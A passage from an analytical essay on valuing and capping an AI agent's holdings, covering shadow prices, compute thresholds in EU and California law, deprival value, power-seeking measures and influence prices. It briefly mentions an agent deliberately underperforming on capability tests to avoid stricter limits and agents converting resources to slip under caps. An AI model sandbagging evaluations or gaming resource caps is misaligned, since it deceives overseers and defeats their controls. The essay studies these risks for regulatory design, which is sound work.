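The social media account in line (d) can be transferred if the platform allows it, but the followers may not stay. Suppose the account is worth $5 million to the agent and no buyer would pay more than $1 million. The agent then has no reason to declare $5 million, because it only has to deter the highest bidder. At m = 0.5, it declares $1 million and keeps the account.

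The rule might work if everything had to be sold together, as the Athenian challenge covered a man's whole estate. If each agent acted through its own company, as Arbel and colleagues want, the operator could declare one price for the company and be required to sell all of it at that price. A buyer would get the login and the account along with the chips, and some customers and followers might not notice the change of owner. But the company that issued the tenders could cancel the login when it learned who had bought the supplier. If it didn't notice the sale, the rule would have let a stranger, possibly a rival bidder, see its unpublished tenders.

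Without such a sale, the rule would also change what agents choose to hold. An agent that converted $1 million of honestly declared compute into insider access would free $1 million of room under the cap, which it could fill with more compute.

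## The case against converting to money

The forced-sale rule fails for the tenders because nobody can lawfully buy access to them. A sceptic about valuation would argue more broadly that if nobody buys or sells a thing, a dollar figure for it reflects only the appraiser's assumptions. On this view, the regulator should count physical units, such as chips, where it can, and forbid or permit everything else outright.

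### Mises and the missing prices

This argument comes from an old dispute about socialism. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, argued that a state that owned every factory, mine and machine could not work out how to use them sensibly. His steps were roughly these:

1. People can rank things, but they have no unit for how much more they want one than another.
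2. Trade supplies a unit. Money prices come out of what everybody in the market is willing to give up, so anyone can use them to add up costs.
3. This works only for things that people trade. Rational production therefore needs markets for machines and raw materials as well as for bread and shoes.
4. If the state owns all the machines and materials, nobody trades them and they have no prices.
5. Planners then can't tell which way of making something costs least. A new railway would make transport cheaper but use up iron, coal and labour, and the planners couldn't add these up or compare the total with the saving.

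Mises argued that without market prices, a planner has no common unit for adding up iron, coal and labour. A cap on the total value of an agent's resources requires the same kind of addition for compute, data, access and influence. But the agent works in a market economy, and Mises granted that a state-owned firm surrounded by private ones can still calculate because it can use their prices. His argument is therefore weak against pricing compute, which companies buy and sell, and much stronger against pricing access.

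Mises also thought it foolish to put a money value on things that aren't traded. Someone planning a waterworks can put a money value on the tourism it would drive away, but not on the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil. People can still weigh that beauty directly, and Mises thought the lack of a price made this easier. A regulator could likewise decide whether an agent should see the tenders without estimating what that access would sell for.

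Part of Mises's argument is awkward for sceptics of converting to money, because he rejected planning in physical units too. Planners can't use tonnes and hours to work out which production method is cheapest. Checking a limit on chips is much simpler, though. It only requires comparing amounts of the same thing, and Mises accepted that anyone can see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800. But a sceptic can't use physical units to work out how many chips are worth one login, and so needs a separate limit for each resource.

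### Prices from a plan

Friedrich Hayek, Lionel Robbins and other economists later made a more practical objection. Planners might find prices by solving equations, but there would be thousands of them, too many for anyone to solve. In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could use trial and error, raising a price when a good ran short and lowering it when there was too much. Nearly 30 years later, he dismissed the objection again, writing that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

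The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had by then found a way to get prices out of a plan. In 1937 engineers asked him how to divide five kinds of wood among eight peeling machines so as to peel as much as possible while keeping the kinds in fixed proportions. The problem contains no prices, but Gardner (1990) explains in *L. V. Kantorovich* that the best plan always comes with a set of numbers that work like prices. At those prices, no machine could do more valuable work than the plan gives it. Koopmans (1975) calls them by their Western name, shadow prices, in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, his lecture for the economics Nobel he shared with Kantorovich. Each shadow price is the gain from one more unit of a limited resource.

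Here is a small invented case. An agent has 100 chip-hours a day and can look up 80 records a day in a private database. It sells forecasts, which take 2 chip-hours and 1 lookup and earn $40 each, and profiles of companies, which take 1 chip-hour and 2 lookups and earn $50 each. If it makes f forecasts and p profiles, it wants to

maximise 40f + 50p

subject to 2f + p ≤ 100 (chip-hours) and f + 2p ≤ 80 (lookups).

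The best plan is 40 forecasts and 20 profiles, which earn $2,600 and use up both resources. With one more chip-hour the agent could earn $2,610, and with one more lookup it could earn $2,620 (allowing fractions of a forecast). The shadow prices are therefore $10 per chip-hour and $20 per lookup.

This is a good but limited answer to Mises, because it gives the lookups a dollar value even though nobody sells them. The values also add up to what the agent earns, since 100 chip-hours at $10 and 80 lookups at $20 come to $2,600. The with-and-without method would have counted the $2,600 twice.

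Mises conceded that planners might value a machine by what they would lose without it, but he denied that they could express all such values in one unit. Kantorovich's method does supply a unit, which is whatever the plan is meant to maximise.

### A calculated price for compute

Pyltsov and Zeng (2026), in *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute*, calculate a price for compute in this way. Their model, which they call a toy example, places three data centres on a standard test electricity grid. For each hour, it calculates which language model requests to serve, which data centre should serve them, and how much power each generator should produce. It maximises the value of the requests served, minus the cost of electricity and a penalty of $50,000 for each megawatt-hour cut from other customers.

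Apart from a small routing cost, the price of a request is

energy used × (local electricity price + shadow price of site power) + chip time × shadow price of chips

The two shadow prices are zero unless the site runs out of power or chips. Pyltsov and Zeng then tried three kinds of trouble at one site and compared the prices at the busiest hour:

| Event at the site | Price of conversation, per million tokens |
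|---|---|
| None | $0.007 |
| Power lines limited to 30% of their rating | $0.270 |
| Site power cut from 25 to 10 megawatts | $0.316 |
| 60% of chips offline | $0.400 |

The price rises 57-fold between the first row and the last, although customers are asking for the same thing. On a normal day there are chips to spare, so serving one more request costs little more than the electricity. The resulting price is less than 2 percent of the lowest posted price the model uses for this kind of request. Pyltsov and Zeng point out that their price doesn't recover the cost of buying the chips, which is most of the cost of running a data centre. This pricing is sensible for scheduling work, but using it to value an agent's holdings would put reserved chips at close to nothing whenever the data centre had spare capacity.

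The calculation also relies on market prices, as Mises would probably have expected. Pyltsov and Zeng took their customers' willingness to pay from posted prices. When capacity runs short, the least valuable requests still competing for it set the price.

### The agent's goal

Pyltsov and Zeng could calculate a price because they had written down a goal, and Kantorovich's engineers had told him what they wanted. Someone overseeing an AI agent may not know what it wants. Suppose the agent with the private database doesn't care about money and only wants to produce as many forecasts, or as many profiles, as it can:

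| Goal | Best plan | Gain from one more chip-hour | Gain from one more lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 40 forecasts, 20 profiles | $10 | $20 |
| Forecasts | 50 forecasts | Half a forecast | None |
| Profiles | 40 profiles | None | Half a profile |

The agent's holdings and abilities are the same in every row. A resource that the plan doesn't use up has a shadow price of zero. If the agent wants forecasts, it has 30 lookups left over, so lookups have a price of zero. If it wants profiles, chips do. In the last two rows the prices aren't in dollars, so an overseer who wanted to add them to other holdings would again face the problem in Mises's first step. A faster computer wouldn't solve this, because the missing information is the goal.

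Even a known goal doesn't always determine a single set of prices. In Gardner's example, a factory has two peeling machines and two kinds of wood. If it wants equal amounts of each kind, the first is worth exactly twice as much as the second. If it wants them in a ratio of one to four, any relative price between one and two fits the same best plan, so a party being appraised could pick the price that suited it.

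Zero prices are a particular problem for a cap, because they reward hoarding. If the money-seeking agent had 250 lookups a day instead of 80, it would make 100 profiles, leave 50 lookups unused, and have a shadow price of zero for lookups. The line for access would fall from $1,600 to nothing after the agent had tripled its access. (The line for compute would rise to $5,000, so in this case the total would still go up.)

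A regulator could specify the goal itself, for instance by calculating what each resource would add to the most damaging plan it could think of. This would at least value resources by their potential for damage, which is what the regulator cares about. But the regulator would have to imagine the plan, guess how much of each resource the plan needs and estimate the damage in dollars, and the operator could dispute every step.

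### Rules that count operations

Some AI law already avoids valuation by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Developers may exceed this threshold, but they take on extra duties if they do.

An outsider can often check the count roughly. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, uses the rule of thumb

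training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters in its largest version and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 4 × 10^25, or four times the threshold. No price enters the calculation, so a discount from a cloud company makes no difference to it.

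Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU rule by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

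The number was set in 2023 and is now out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission, which can change the number without new legislation, hadn't committed to one. France and Germany had wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. So people still push for a convenient number when the threshold is physical, but they have one argument about a number that applies to everybody instead of many private arguments about individual holdings.

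California's SB 53 sets one threshold in computing operations and another in dollars. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model. If they and their affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, they must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Revenue is already in dollars, so the second threshold needs no appraisal. Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. The state's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

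Neither law limits how much computing anyone may do. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes such a limit in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. It would start at 10^27 total operations for any AI model's output and 10^20 operations per second for a running system. Aguirre argues that regulators with good rules can count and audit compute with little ambiguity, and that chips could enforce the limit, for example by stopping after a licensed number of operations until somebody renewed the licence. No government seems to have adopted the proposal. Aguirre accepts that better algorithms may make the limits too loose or even irrelevant, and that cheaper hardware will make them harder to maintain.

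### What a count leaves out

The example agent's 200 reserved chips would probably fall below all of these thresholds. An H100 can perform nearly 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, so 200 of them running at full speed for a year would perform about 6 × 10^24. In 8-bit arithmetic they are twice as fast and could in theory reach 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. Counting therefore needs conventions too, including the disputed conversion rates between makes of chip. But a regulator can settle these conventions once, in public, and an inspector then only has to count the chips, without the adjustments that a price needs.

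Osogami's more serious objection is that training operations are a poor measure of what an agent can do. Much of an agent's ability to reason comes from computing done while it runs. This computing is harder to count, because many copies may work in parallel, one run can store results for another to use, and an agent that keeps learning has no clear line between training and use. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement, and extend the limit gradually as shorter sequences prove safe. Such a limit also avoids valuation and would apply even to an agent with very few resources. It would still need a firm definition of an action, since an agent could write a program that does a thousand things and then run it in one step.

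Access and influence lack even a disputed unit of measurement. An inspector can count logins and followers, but a login may give access to a single folder or to all of a company's systems, and followers differ just as much.

Separate limits also let an agent exchange one kind of resource for another, a problem that a single cap was meant to solve. An agent at its limit for chips could spend its cash on private investigators or a friendly trade association, and neither would appear in a count of chips, records or logins.

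Even a complete list of separate limits would be less flexible than a single cap. Under a $10 million cap, an agent may hold $10 million of compute if it holds nothing else. If the regulator replaced the cap with four equal limits and kept the total the same, each limit would be worth $2.5 million, and an agent that needed only compute could hold a quarter of what it could before. If each limit were worth $10 million instead, an agent could hold $40 million in total. The regulator faces this choice whatever units it uses.

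### A mixed rule

These objections are much weaker against a rule that uses each approach where it works. With invented limits, it might look like this:

| Holding | Rule | Result for the example agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and anything with a quoted market price | A cap in money | Depends on its cash |
| (a) Reserved compute | At most 250 H100s, or the equivalent from a published conversion table | Complies, with 200 |
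| (b) Customer logs | Permission for a stated purpose, and deletion after a year | Needs permission |
| (c) Sight of the tenders | Forbidden unless the buyer agrees in writing | In breach, unless the buyer has agreed |
| (d) Social media account | Permission for each account, with a person approving posts | Needs permission |

Aguirre similarly distinguishes developments that governments should prohibit, which need precise definitions, from those they should manage, which need strong institutions. A prohibition suits access to the tenders fairly well, because the buyer has either agreed to the access or not, and an inspector can compare the agent's credentials with a list of permitted ones. Since the prohibition doesn't depend on what the access is worth, the operator gains nothing by arguing that it is worth little.

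An official still has to judge whether to let an agent keep 4 million conversations, and may judge badly or under pressure from the operator. But that judgement depends on whether the agent needs the records for its job, which the official can decide without forecasting income or choosing a discount rate. It is harder to write a rule for access that comes without a credential, such as when an official always takes the agent's calls.

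The rule must also set a default for resources that aren't on the list. If they are allowed, the agent can build them up freely until the regulator notices. If they are forbidden, an operator would need approval for every new kind of tool or contact, and the regulator would soon be approving most requests without reading them.

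## Whether to count value to the holder or exchange value

A regulator that sets a cap in money still has to decide whether to count exchange value or value to the holder. Exchange value is what a resource would fetch if the agent sold it. Value to the holder is how much worse off the agent would be without it. For cash the two are equal. In the forced-sale example, which used invented figures, the social media account in line (d) would fetch $1 million from the highest bidder but was worth $5 million to the agent. The tenders in line (c) have a lawful exchange value of zero, however much the agent gains from seeing them.

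Exchange value has the advantage that an outsider can check it against what other people paid, and it doesn't depend on what the agent wants. But a cap is meant to limit what an agent can do, and a resource that nobody could buy may let it do a great deal, which is a reason to count value to the holder. Value to the holder also changes with the agent's skill. If the developer switches the agent to a stronger model, the 200 chips fetch the same price, but the agent can do more with them.

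Part of the disagreement is about how an agent converts one resource into another, which was the original reason for a single cap. If the agent sells the resource, exchange value is the right measure, because that is what the agent would then have available to spend. But an agent can also convert a resource by using it. For example, it can't sell its view of the tenders, but it can use that view to win contracts that bring in cash.

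### A laundry in Omaha

Courts have to choose between the two values when a government takes private property. In November 1942 the US Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha to wash clothes for its personnel, and kept the plant until March 1946. The company had nowhere else to work, so it stopped serving its customers. A jury awarded it $70,000 a year in rent, plus an amount for worn machinery, but the trial court wouldn't let the jury consider the lost customers.

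In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court held that when the government takes property, it owes the owner only the value that could be transferred to another owner. The Court reasoned that transferable value has an "external validity" that makes it a fair measure of what the public should pay, whereas value to a particular owner depends on personal needs and attachments. The Court also refused to count what the government gained. It still sent the case back, because a buyer might have paid something for the laundry's customer lists and customer loyalty.

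This reasoning fits a cap less well. The laundry wanted a high figure, and a limit based on what other people would pay kept its claim from growing. An operator under a cap wants a low figure, so it would willingly leave out whatever is valuable only to its own agent. The Court also made an exception for property that is seldom exchanged and so has no market price. For such property, a court may use value to the owner as an indication of what others would pay. Most of the agent's holdings would fall under this exception.

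### When a market ties the two together

Let V(R) be the most the agent can achieve with resources R, measured in dollars for now. The value to the agent of an extra resource r is

V(R + r) − V(R)

Suppose anyone can rent or sublet an H100 for $2.40 an hour. An agent gains by renting another chip if it would bring in more than that, and by subletting its least useful chip if that one brings in less. It stops adjusting when the last chip brings in about $2.40, so the value to the holder at the margin is about the market price. IFAC, the International Federation of Accountants, argues similarly in a 2012 draft framework for public-sector accounts that in a good market an asset can't be worth less to its holder than the price, because the holder could sell it, or more than the price, because the holder could buy another.

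The argument applies to the last chip, not the whole set. If a year's work on 200 chips is worth $20 million, the average chip brings in about $11.40 an hour, even though the 200th brings in only $2.40.

Buying and selling prices usually differ, so they set a range for value to the holder instead of a single figure. If the agent could rent at $2.40 but sublet at only $1.90, line (a) would be worth between $3.33 million and $4.20 million to it. Horton, Macve and Serafeim (2011), in *'Deprival Value' vs 'Fair Value' Measurement for Contract Liabilities*, point out that where markets exist, value to the holder always lies between two such prices, so judgement is needed only to choose a point between them. Here, the operator's judgement could change the figure by less than $0.9 million. But a ban on resale removes the lower limit and a shortage removes the upper one, so if both apply, no market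 price restricts the figure.

A cap can also make value to the holder differ from exchange value. An agent that has reached its cap can't rent another chip, even if that chip would bring in $6 an hour and cost $2.40. An extra chip is then worth more to the agent than its price, and the difference comes from the shadow price of room under the cap. Losing a chip costs the agent only the price of a replacement, because the loss frees enough room to rent one.

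### Bonbright's rule

The American economist James Bonbright proposed a way to combine the two values in *The Valuation of Property* (1937). A thing is worth to its owner whatever the owner would lose by being deprived of it. Accountants later called this deprival value and wrote it as

deprival value = the lower of replacement cost and recoverable amount

recoverable amount = the higher of resale value and value in use

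An owner who loses something worth replacing will replace it, so the loss is only the replacement cost. If it isn't worth replacing, the owner loses what it would have brought in through sale or use.

Suppose the contract for the reserved chips forbids resale, so their resale value is zero. Equivalent capacity costs $4.2 million, and the chips will do work worth $20 million to the agent. The recoverable amount is therefore $20 million, but the chips are valued at the lower replacement cost of $4.2 million. If every provider sells out, the agent can't replace the chips at any price. As Horton and colleagues explain, replacement cost is then in effect infinite, so the chips' value becomes $20 million.

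| Situation | Resale value | Value in use | Replacement cost | Deprival value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent capacity for sale | 0 | $20 million | $4.2 million | $4.2 million |
| Capacity sold out | 0 | $20 million | No replacement | $20 million |
| Agent's project cancelled | 0 | 0 | $4.2 million | 0 |
| Project cancelled, subletting allowed at $1.90 | $3.3 million | 0 | $4.2 million | $3.3 million |

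The usual argument for recording chips that will do $20 million of work at their replacement cost of $4.2 million is that an agent with $4.2 million in cash could rent the same chips. This no longer holds once capacity sells out. Exchange value would be close to zero both before and after that point because resale is banned. For this holding, the rule is the better guide to what the agent can do.

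Horton and colleagues warn against applying the formula too mechanically, since what matters is the effect of the loss on all the holder's future income. The earlier example of a nine-month shortage shows why. An agent that lost its chips would miss nine months of work, worth $15 million if the work is spread evenly over the year. If the price then returned to $2.40, the agent would pay $1.05 million for the last three months of capacity. Its total loss would be about $16 million, which doesn't appear in any column of the table.

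Deprival value introduces a new question for an operator to dispute: whether an equivalent is for sale. In the example, the answer changes the valuation by $15.8 million, far more than all the earlier arguments over discounts for contract length and ageing. An operator would say that some older chips in another country were close enough to count as equivalent. A regulator could settle this for everyone by asking the cloud providers each month what capacity they had left.

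A chip shortage would also put an agent over a $10 million cap overnight, even if the agent acquired nothing. Counting the increase may be right, since the agent's chips now give it an advantage that nobody can buy, but operators couldn't plan for it. Valuing the chips as of the day the agent got them would solve that problem, but it would also let an agent stock up just before a shortage.

The third row of the table is more worrying because, like the income method, it gives no value to chips that the agent has no plans for. IFAC's version of replacement cost has a similar effect. If a school has room for 500 pupils but will only ever need room for 100, its replacement cost is that of a school for 100. By the same logic, an agent that holds 200 chips and needs 40 would report $0.84 million. The IFAC draft also uses the price that the holder itself would pay, including any bulk discount. A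 large operator that rents at $1.80 an hour would therefore report $3.15 million for chips that a small one reports at $4.20 million.

Companies already use half of Bonbright's rule in their accounts. To check whether an asset is overstated in the books, AASB's *Measuring recoverable amount*, part of Australia's accounting standards, tells companies to find the higher of the asset's value in use and its fair value less the costs of disposal. If either figure is above the recorded amount, the company needn't estimate the other. Auditors are therefore used to looking for recoverable amounts that are too high, but under a cap they would need to look for ones that are too low.

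### Averaging over goals

Value in use, like the income method, assumes that the holder wants money. That assumption doesn't fit the holders of most public assets, which provide services and earn nothing, so IFAC's draft uses replacement cost instead. Replacement cost works for an agent's chips, but not for access that the agent could never replace.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a kind of value to the holder that doesn't require anyone to know the holder's goal. They treat power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and measure it by how well a perfect decision-maker would do on average across them:

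POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average over goals R of [best(R, s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present situation, including everything it holds. A goal R scores every situation the agent could be in. The term best(R, s) is the highest total score the agent could collect from s onwards, with each later step discounted by a further factor γ between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s), the score for the starting situation, because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

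Suppose each goal gives every situation a random score between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one situation gets that situation's score, which averages 1/2. If it can choose between two situations and stay in the one it prefers, it gets the higher of two random scores, which averages 2/3. With n situations to choose from, the average is n ÷ (n + 1). We can therefore calculate, without knowing the agent's goal, that a login that gave a stuck agent one alternative would add 1/6 to its power.

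But the average depends on which goals somebody chose to include. If they all favoured the dead end, for example because the agent wanted to be switched off, the dead end would have the highest power. Turner and colleagues deal with this by comparing all the ways of reshuffling which situations get which scores. If one situation offers a copy of another's options plus some extra ones, at least as many reshuffles give it more power than the other as give it less. This is a good reason to think that extra options usually mean extra power. However, it only ranks the two situations, and setting a cap requires knowing how far apart they are.

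Random scores also treat all options alike. Going from two options to three raises the average by 0.08, while going from two to ten raises it by 0.24, so a login that gave access to eight harmless folders would count for about three times as much as one that gave access to a single power station. A regulator could give more weight to dangerous goals, but it would have to defend the weights.

Nobody can calculate this measure for a real agent. It requires a complete list of possible situations and the probability that each action leads from one to another. An environment of only 50 on-off switches would already have about 10^15 situations. The theory also assumes that the agent can see its whole situation and always acts perfectly, neither of which is usual outside small test problems. Turner and colleagues note that finding the best course of action is hard even for one goal, and the measure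 averages over infinitely many.

A rougher version can be computed. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a training method that rewards an agent for doing its task and penalises it for changing its ability to do a range of other tasks. The method produced cautious behaviour in small grid worlds, even when the other tasks were random, and later worked in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells that live or die by simple rules. This shows that a limited set of goals can be a useful substitute for all possible ones. However, these were toy worlds, and the method penalises changes in what an agent can do, whereas a cap would limit the level of that ability.

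### Resources that work together

A cap on an agent's resources adds up the values of separate items, but the abilities those items provide don't always add. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says there is no agreed single number for how much an AI system can bring about. It joins capability, access and similar properties with plus signs, but cautions that the signs mean combination, not arithmetic.

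Suppose (all figures invented) that an agent could gain $1 million from a set of database credentials alone, by reading a few records, and $4 million from some chips alone. With both, it could analyse the whole database and gain $11 million.

| How the appraiser values each resource | Credentials | Compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | $1 million | $4 million | $5 million |
| By what the agent would lose without it | $7 million | $10 million | $17 million |
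| Shapley split | $4 million | $7 million | $11 million |

Only the last row adds up to what the agent can actually gain. The method comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It imagines the agent acquiring its resources one at a time, records what each one adds, and averages over every possible order. With two resources A and B, the share of A is

½ × [V(A) + V(A and B) − V(B)]

For the credentials, the split gives ½ × (1 + 11 − 4) = $4 million. The split also handles duplicate logins, each of which the with-and-without method values at zero. If either login alone is worth $1 million and the second adds nothing, the split assigns each $0.5 million.

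Shapley's method requires a value for every combination of holdings. Four holdings have 16 combinations, counting the empty one, and 30 have more than a billion. A regulator checking only whether the agent is over its cap needs just the value of all the holdings together. IFAC likewise accepts that when assets earn income jointly, an accountant can find their value in use only by valuing the group and then dividing the result.

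The split can mislead anyone who uses it to decide what an agent should give up. Suppose a regulator wants to bring the $11 million down to $6 million. Removing the credentials would be enough, because the compute is worth less without them and the total would fall by $7 million. But the split assigns the credentials only $4 million, so a regulator relying on it would conclude that removing them isn't enough.

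Exchange value has the same problem, because an appraiser still has to decide whether to price the chips and the credentials separately or as a bundle. Horton and colleagues note that every valuation method has this difficulty when applied to anything smaller than a whole firm.

### What buyers pay for control

Company shares are some of the best evidence that a bundle can be worth more than its parts. Every ordinary share in a company gets the same dividend, but somebody who owns enough of them controls the company and may gain in ways that other shareholders don't.

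Dyck and Zingales (2002), in *Private Benefits of Control*, used 412 sales of controlling blocks in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000 to measure the gains that go only to a controlling shareholder. They compared the price per share that the buyer paid for the block with the market price after the announcement. The market price reflects what small shareholders expect to receive, so the difference should reflect the controller's additional gains. Suppose a company has 100 million shares trading at $10, and a buyer pays $13.50 each for 40 million of them. The buyer has paid $140 million above the market price, or 14 percent of the company's market value.

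The value of control averaged 14 percent, ranging from minus 4 percent in Japan to 65 percent in Brazil. It can be negative because the controller ties up a lot of money in one company, and may lose reputation or face lawsuits if the company fails. Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control* gives the same average for the 393 sales in the published version of the study.

An appraiser who valued the block in the example at the market price of each share would report $400 million, though the block had just sold for $540 million. The study shows that the price of a small piece is a poor guide to what the whole lets its holder do. It doesn't show that exchange value is always too low, because the $540 million is also an exchange value. The buyer may value control at more than it paid, so the premium could still understate the value to the holder.

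Dyck and Zingales explain that such gains are hard to measure directly because a controller can keep a benefit only if the other shareholders can't prove its size in court. Otherwise they would claim their share. Dyck and Zingales give the example of an executive who learns of a promising opportunity in another line of business. The company could sell the information but would probably get very little for it, while the executive could make good use of it. Insider access can likewise have a very low exchange value and a high value to its holder, and it is hard to appraise because its value depends on secrecy.

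The premium also seems to depend on how closely other people are watching. It was lower in countries where more people read newspapers and more companies paid the taxes they owed, although many national institutions vary together, so the study couldn't firmly separate their effects. If the same applies to agents, a regulator could reduce what access is worth to its holder by monitoring how the holder uses it, without taking the access away. Exchange value wouldn't reflect that reduction if the access had never been sold.

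Averages like these go out of date. *International private benefits of control* (Nguyen and Liu, 2011) studied sales from 1999 to 2007 and found that the gains from control had fallen significantly. A regulator that adopted 14 percent as a standard addition for control would have needed to revise it within a few years.

### Five dollars or eighty

For value to the holder, IFAC treats what the holder would lose without the resource as the same as what it would rationally pay to get the resource if it didn't have it. People often give very different answers when asked for two such amounts.

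*How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (Winegar and Sunstein, 2019) reports a survey of 2,416 Americans. The median person would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would demand $80 a month to allow access to it. The second figure is 16 times the first, whereas researchers often find a ratio of about two. People also demanded much more when reminded that the data included health records than when reminded that it included demographic details.

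Surveys about imaginary payments are weak evidence of what people would do with real money, but a field experiment in *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) also found markedly different values depending on whether people could accept money to disclose private information or pay to protect it. The order in which people saw the choices affected the results too.

Some gap is reasonable, because people can't pay more than they have but can ask for as much as they like. That probably doesn't explain a gap of $75 a month. Whatever the cause, an appraiser who asks a holder what something is worth can get very different figures depending on which of two fair questions they ask. An operator would prefer to say what it would pay for its customer logs if it had none.

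Neither study measures what the logs are worth to an agent, because the participants were valuing their own privacy. Customers could lose a lot from an agent holding their data, even if the agent gains little, and neither exchange value nor value to the holder includes that loss. The gap may also be smaller for companies that trade regularly than for consumers, and it isn't clear whether AI agents would show one at all.

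### What would settle it

The choice between value to the holder and exchange value hardly matters for chips that anyone can rent and sublet, and exchange value is easier to check. But access that nobody can sell has an exchange value of zero, which is plainly wrong as a measure of what the agent can do. It is an open question how well market prices track an agent's abilities for resources between these two extremes.

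An experiment could test how well exchange value stands in for value to the holder. Researchers would choose a set of goals in advance, including some that a regulator would want to prevent, and put the agent in a copy of its working environment. They would then vary the resources it holds and record how often it succeeds. This would measure V(R + r) − V(R) directly, in success rates instead of dollars. Exchange value would be a reasonable stand-in if $1 million of extra compute and $1 million of extra data raised the success rate by similar amounts, but not if a login that looked worthless raised it more than $5 million of chips did. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

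The test would be large but possible. Four holdings give 16 combinations, so attempting 50 goals 20 times with each combination would take 16,000 runs. A bigger difficulty is that a copied environment can include real chips and data but not a real buyer's trust or 1.5 million real followers, the holdings for which market prices are least useful. An agent might also do badly on purpose if it could tell that a good result would tighten its limit. The results would apply only to the model tested, so an operator that upgraded its agent would need to repeat the test.

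Records of what agents do in ordinary work would help resolve the disagreement about conversion. If agents gain resources mostly by selling things they already hold, a cap based on exchange value would catch most of the growth, but if they do it mostly by using access and data that they never sell, the cap would catch very little until the cash arrived.

A regulator that had good results from the experiment might prefer to limit the agent's success rate directly rather than convert the results back into dollars. For example, it could refuse any combination of holdings that let the agent achieve a listed harmful goal more than one time in a hundred. It would then not need Shapley's split or a price, but operators would lobby over which goals to list instead.

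## Whether what influence costs shows what it can do

Most of the running totals have left out line (d), the social media account with 1.5 million followers. An appraiser could use many prices to value it. Advertisers pay per thousand views, campaigns calculate the cost of each extra vote, and grey-market sellers offer fake followers in bulk.

The case for using these prices is that buyers have money at stake. A campaign that pays $50 to show an advertisement 1,000 times presumably expects at least $50 worth of effect, and would spend the money elsewhere if it could persuade people more cheaply. The objection is that some influence that decides outcomes costs almost nothing, so a cap based on cost could miss it.

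The choice of price can decide whether the example agent complies with the $10 million cap. Line (d) is worth $15,000 at an invented price of $0.01 per fake follower, but $3 million at an invented price of $2 per real follower won by advertising. With the reserved compute at $4.20 million, the logs at $2.6 million and the tenders at $0.68 million, the total is about $7.5 million using the fake-follower price and $10.5 million using the advertising price.

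"Influence" covers reach (how many people see a message), persuasion (how many of them change their minds) and control (whether the agent gets the decision it was aiming for), but most market prices are for reach.

### What fake accounts cost

Online platforms usually text a code to the phone number of anyone opening an account. Sellers with racks of SIM cards receive these codes for a fee, which lets customers open fake accounts in bulk. In December 2025 a University of Cambridge team launched an index of these fees, which the university described in *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The team found 17 sellers and kept the ten with the most web traffic. It calculates the index from four of those ten at a time. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the *Science* article behind the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

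| Country | Average fee per account, year to July 2025 | Fees for 1.5 million accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $7.4 million |
| Australia | $3.24 | $4.9 million |
| United States | $0.26 | $390,000 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $150,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $120,000 |

A fake Japanese account costs about 60 times as much as a Russian one, but it presumably doesn't have 60 times the influence. The researchers attribute the high Japanese and Australian prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. Quality also varies between sellers. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent.

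Demand for influence seems to affect some of these prices. The team looked at eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections and found that the price of fake accounts rose by an average of 15 percent on WhatsApp and 12 percent on Telegram, but found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. WhatsApp and Telegram users can see which country a phone number comes from, so a foreign campaign needs local accounts, whereas a Facebook account registered anywhere can post about any election. A steady Facebook price is therefore not evidence that people have stopped trying to sway voters there.

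Fake followers cost less than fake accounts, presumably because a seller can use the same account for many customers. According to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, €10 buys 90,000 fake views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A like therefore costs about a tenth of a cent and a comment about five cents, so $0.01 for a follower is plausible. Buying followers raises the count on the buyer's profile, which may impress real people, but the fake followers can't be persuaded of anything.

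### What it costs to change a mind

A better measure would be the cost of each person persuaded:

cost per person persuaded = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who change their minds

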